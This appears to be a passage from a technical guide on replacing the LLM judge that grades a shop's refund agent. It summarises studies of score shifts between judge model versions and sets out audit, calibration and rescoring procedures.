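Here z lists the judge's assessment on each criterion, w is the weight it gives to each, b is a fixed amount added to every item, and g converts the total to the scoring scale. A new version can change b, w or g, and each change needs a different response.

In this invented example, the judge rates two runs by the shop's agent. Run A gets 9 for handling the refund and 4 for communication, while run B gets 6 for the refund and 9 for communication. The old judge weights the refund at 0.7 and communication at 0.3.

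| Judge | Run A | Run B | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old judge | 7.5 | 6.9 | – |
| New judge, whole scale moved (b falls by 1) | 6.5 | 5.9 | Calibrate |
| New judge, order changed (weights of 0.4 and 0.6) | 6.0 | 7.8 | Rescore |
| New judge, no longer discriminates (g is flat) | 7 | 7 | Withhold |

If the new judge shifts all scores by about the same amount, the shop can correct for it, for example by adding a point to the new scores or lowering the pass mark. If the new judge ranks the runs differently, no such correction works, because two runs with the same old score can get different new scores. The shop then has to grade the old runs again with the new judge or keep the old judge. If the new judge gives nearly every run the same score, its scores can't distinguish good runs from bad ones, and the shop shouldn't use it with that prompt.

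Zhang and Yang tested three pairs of open models on research proposals that expert reviewers had already assessed. They kept the exact model files fixed. In the table, shifts are in standard deviations, and separation is how far apart the judge scores sound and flawed proposals.

| Change of judge | Average shift | Top 30% of proposals replaced | Separation, old to new | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
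| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 more lenient | 37% | 1.88 to 3.17 | Scale moved |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 stricter (could be zero) | 39% | 1.00 to 3.92 | Order changed |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 59% | 0.73 to 0.24 | Stopped discriminating |

The new Mistral gave 93% of proposals the same score. Its average moved by less than half a standard deviation, so a team watching only the average would have seen a slightly more generous judge. Reading its explanations wouldn't have revealed the problem either, because the model failed only at turning its assessments into scores. It still wrote a different explanation for each proposal, and its lists of defects still distinguished sound proposals from flawed ones.

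That failure depended on the prompt and the task. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning cut the share of anchors that received the most common score from about 90% to between 50% and 73%. When the same model reviewed code, it gave its most common score to only 31% of items.

Gemma shows that an average shift near zero can hide large changes. The new version was stricter on weak proposals by 0.80 standard deviations and more lenient on strong ones by 0.43. That could just mean it uses more of the scale, which wouldn't change the order of the proposals. The rankings are better evidence that the order changed, since their correlation between versions was 0.51, compared with 0.70 and 0.82 when each version scored the proposals twice. The new order may well be an improvement, since the new Gemma matched the reviewers' soundness scores better than any of the other five judges did, but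 old and new scores still can't go on the same chart.

Even for Qwen, where calibration could repair most of the average shift, a straight-line correction removed less than 8% of the variation in how individual proposals moved. Some of that movement is ordinary noise, since 24% to 29% of the top set changed when the same Qwen version scored the proposals twice.

### An audit of about 200 calls

Zhang and Yang propose a test to run before a new judge scores anything important. Both versions grade a few dozen anchors that include known good and known bad items, for about 200 model calls in total. The team then asks three questions in order:

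1. Does one score cover more than half the anchors, or is the separation between good and bad below 0.30? If so, withhold the new judge.
2. Do the two versions' rankings agree less than each version agrees with itself? If so, rescore or keep the old judge.
3. Do the versions disagree about more than 10% of accept-or-reject decisions? If so, calibrate.

The researchers tried the audit on two pairs of commercial models that had not been used to set the thresholds. GPT-5.5 was 0.45 standard deviations stricter than GPT-5.4, and DeepSeek's larger V4 model was 0.42 standard deviations more lenient than its smaller one. The audit recommended calibration for both pairs. For the GPT pair, a larger check on 220 proposals confirmed that the scale had moved, and calibration cut disagreement about acceptance from 33% to 19%.

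These tests used only the questions about discrimination and accept-or-reject decisions, so they support only part of the procedure. On the published figures, both Qwen and the GPT pair would have needed rescoring under the ranking question, because in both cases the two versions agreed with each other less than either agreed with itself. A team that follows all three questions as written should expect to rescore most of the time.

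The thresholds are also conventions that the researchers formalised after seeing some of their data. Anchors can misstate the size of a change. For the GPT pair, disagreement about acceptance was 12.5% on the anchors but 33% on the larger set. For Gemma, the anchors overstated the shift. The audit is therefore good at catching a broken judge with a small sample, but a result near a threshold needs a larger sample of ordinary items.

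### Version changes in essay grading

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, borrowed methods that examination boards use to check human markers. Twelve models graded 977 Portuguese school essays from 0 to 1,000, and the analysis followed a plan written in advance. In five pairs of models, an older version could be compared with a newer one.

| Change of judge | Average shift in points |
|---|---|
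| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | 45 more lenient |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | 133 stricter |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | 19 stricter |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | 125 more lenient |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 Maverick | 71 stricter |

All five shifts were larger than chance would explain, and they went in both directions, even within the Sonnet line, so a team can't assume that newer judges are stricter. Correlation with human scores hardly reveals these differences, because a judge that takes 100 points off every essay still ranks the essays in the same order. The correlation stayed between 0.47 and 0.56 for all twelve judges.

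If both versions grade the same 20 essays, a simple paired test would detect each of the four larger shifts at least 86% of the time. Detecting the 19-point shift would take about 100 essays. This is a far easier problem than the one Yitao Li's alarm addresses, because the team knows when the change happened and can compare the two versions directly.

Calibration on 100 human-scored essays removed almost all of the 133-point fall on average, but individual decisions remained poor. With a pass mark of 600, Nova Lite at first wrongly failed 56% of all essays and wrongly passed 1%. After calibration, it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%. A shop that calibrated a strict judge this way could close many more unresolved requests, so it needs to recheck its false-pass rate after any adjustment.

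Sunkavalli also lost a judge partway through, when the hosting platform withdrew access to Sonnet 4. The model had graded the Portuguese essays but not yet a second set in English.

### Why pairwise comparisons look more stable

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) found smaller effects. It compared four sizes of Qwen3 and four successive releases of MiniMax M2 on three datasets in which the judge picks the better of two answers and one in which it grades short technical answers. Only the step from the smallest Qwen3 to the next size clearly improved accuracy, and only on two of the datasets. No MiniMax release differed significantly from the one before it.

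This is compatible with the essay results. A judge that becomes harsher on both answers will usually still pick the same one, so picking a winner hides changes in strictness. A shop's judge gives each run a pass or a fail, so the essay study is the more relevant warning.

An experiment by Yang and colleagues shows why a team should keep every raw reply when it compares judges. Pairs of judges debated each case, and accuracy rose by up to 32 points between the first round and the final verdict. But the code had counted any unreadable first-round reply as a vote for answer A, and nobody had saved the replies, so the researchers couldn't tell how much of the gain came from the debate.

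### What may not carry over to agent runs

The studies of judge replacement graded proposals, essays and short answers, and *Who Drifted* used chat answers and summaries, but none of them graded agent trajectories. The size of the shifts is the result least likely to transfer to trajectories. Two judges that both see the payment record may disagree less about whether a refund exists, which is a question of fact, than about whether a proposal is sound. But a trajectory is much longer, and a new model may overlook different parts of it than the old one did.

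The audit's thresholds don't fit yes-or-no verdicts either. If the agent succeeds on 93% of returns, a perfect judge will give 93% of them the same verdict. For an outcome verdict, the shop should instead check whether the judge still passes most successes and rejects nearly all failures. The shop also has no scale to calibrate unless the judge produces a score behind its verdict.

Grading coding agents can also take far more tokens than the 600 or so per grade that Li assumed. At the average length of a coding trajectory in RuVerBench, each grade would take about 50,000 tokens, so grading 200 anchors once would take about 10 million.

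The limited evidence from agents also indicates that replacing a judge can change the grades. *OneDayAgent* lost 3 points on identical work when its judge was replaced, but without human labels it is hard to tell which judge was more accurate. Rosset and colleagues ran the Universal Verifier's scoring on several models with the same rubric. GPT-5.2 was the most conservative scorer, but the older GPT-5.1 agreed best with people. A team worried about false passes might prefer GPT-5.2, while a researcher measuring success rates might prefer GPT-5.1.

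### Replacing the judge behind a default

While the shop tests a candidate judge, it keeps using the old judge to decide which returns to close. The shop records the candidate's identity and keeps the candidate unchanged throughout the test.

Both judges first grade the whole anchor set several times. The shop compares their false passes and false fails separately, and checks how often each judge gives the same item different grades. If the candidate passes failures that the old judge reliably rejected, the shop can drop it before staff spend time on new labels.

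Next, both judges grade the same recent runs by the current agent. Staff label every run on which the judges disagree, without seeing which judge gave which grade. Suppose the judges disagree on 30 of 400 returns, and staff agree with the new judge on 22 and the old one on 8. The new judge is then more accurate by (22 − 8) / 400, or 3.5 percentage points. But if 5 of the 8 are failed returns that the new judge passed, and about 100 of the 400 returns failed, the new judge's false-pass rate is at least 5%. That exceeds the shop's 2% limit, so the new judge is unsuitable for this gate despite being more accurate overall.

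Disagreements can't reveal mistakes that both judges make, so staff should also read a random sample of the returns both passed. If they read 100 and find no errors, the judges are likely to be wrong about fewer than about 3% of the returns they both passed.

The shop then has to revalidate the whole gate by repeating the silent running and the limited release, because a new judge's comments may lead the agent to fail in new ways. Old human labels remain useful because they describe the runs, not the judge. The new judge can grade those runs again, and comparing its grades with the labels gives its error rates.

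If the provider withdraws the old judge before these tests are finished, staff should go back to reading every return and not let the new judge close requests until it has been tested.

On the day of the switch, the shop sets a new baseline for the anchor alarm and starts a new score series. To link the two series, the new judge grades a sample of runs from before the switch. Suppose the old judge passed 60% of October's returns and the new judge passes 57% of the same returns. A November pass rate of 58% under the new judge is then a rise of 1 point, although a chart that joined the two series would show a fall of 2 points.
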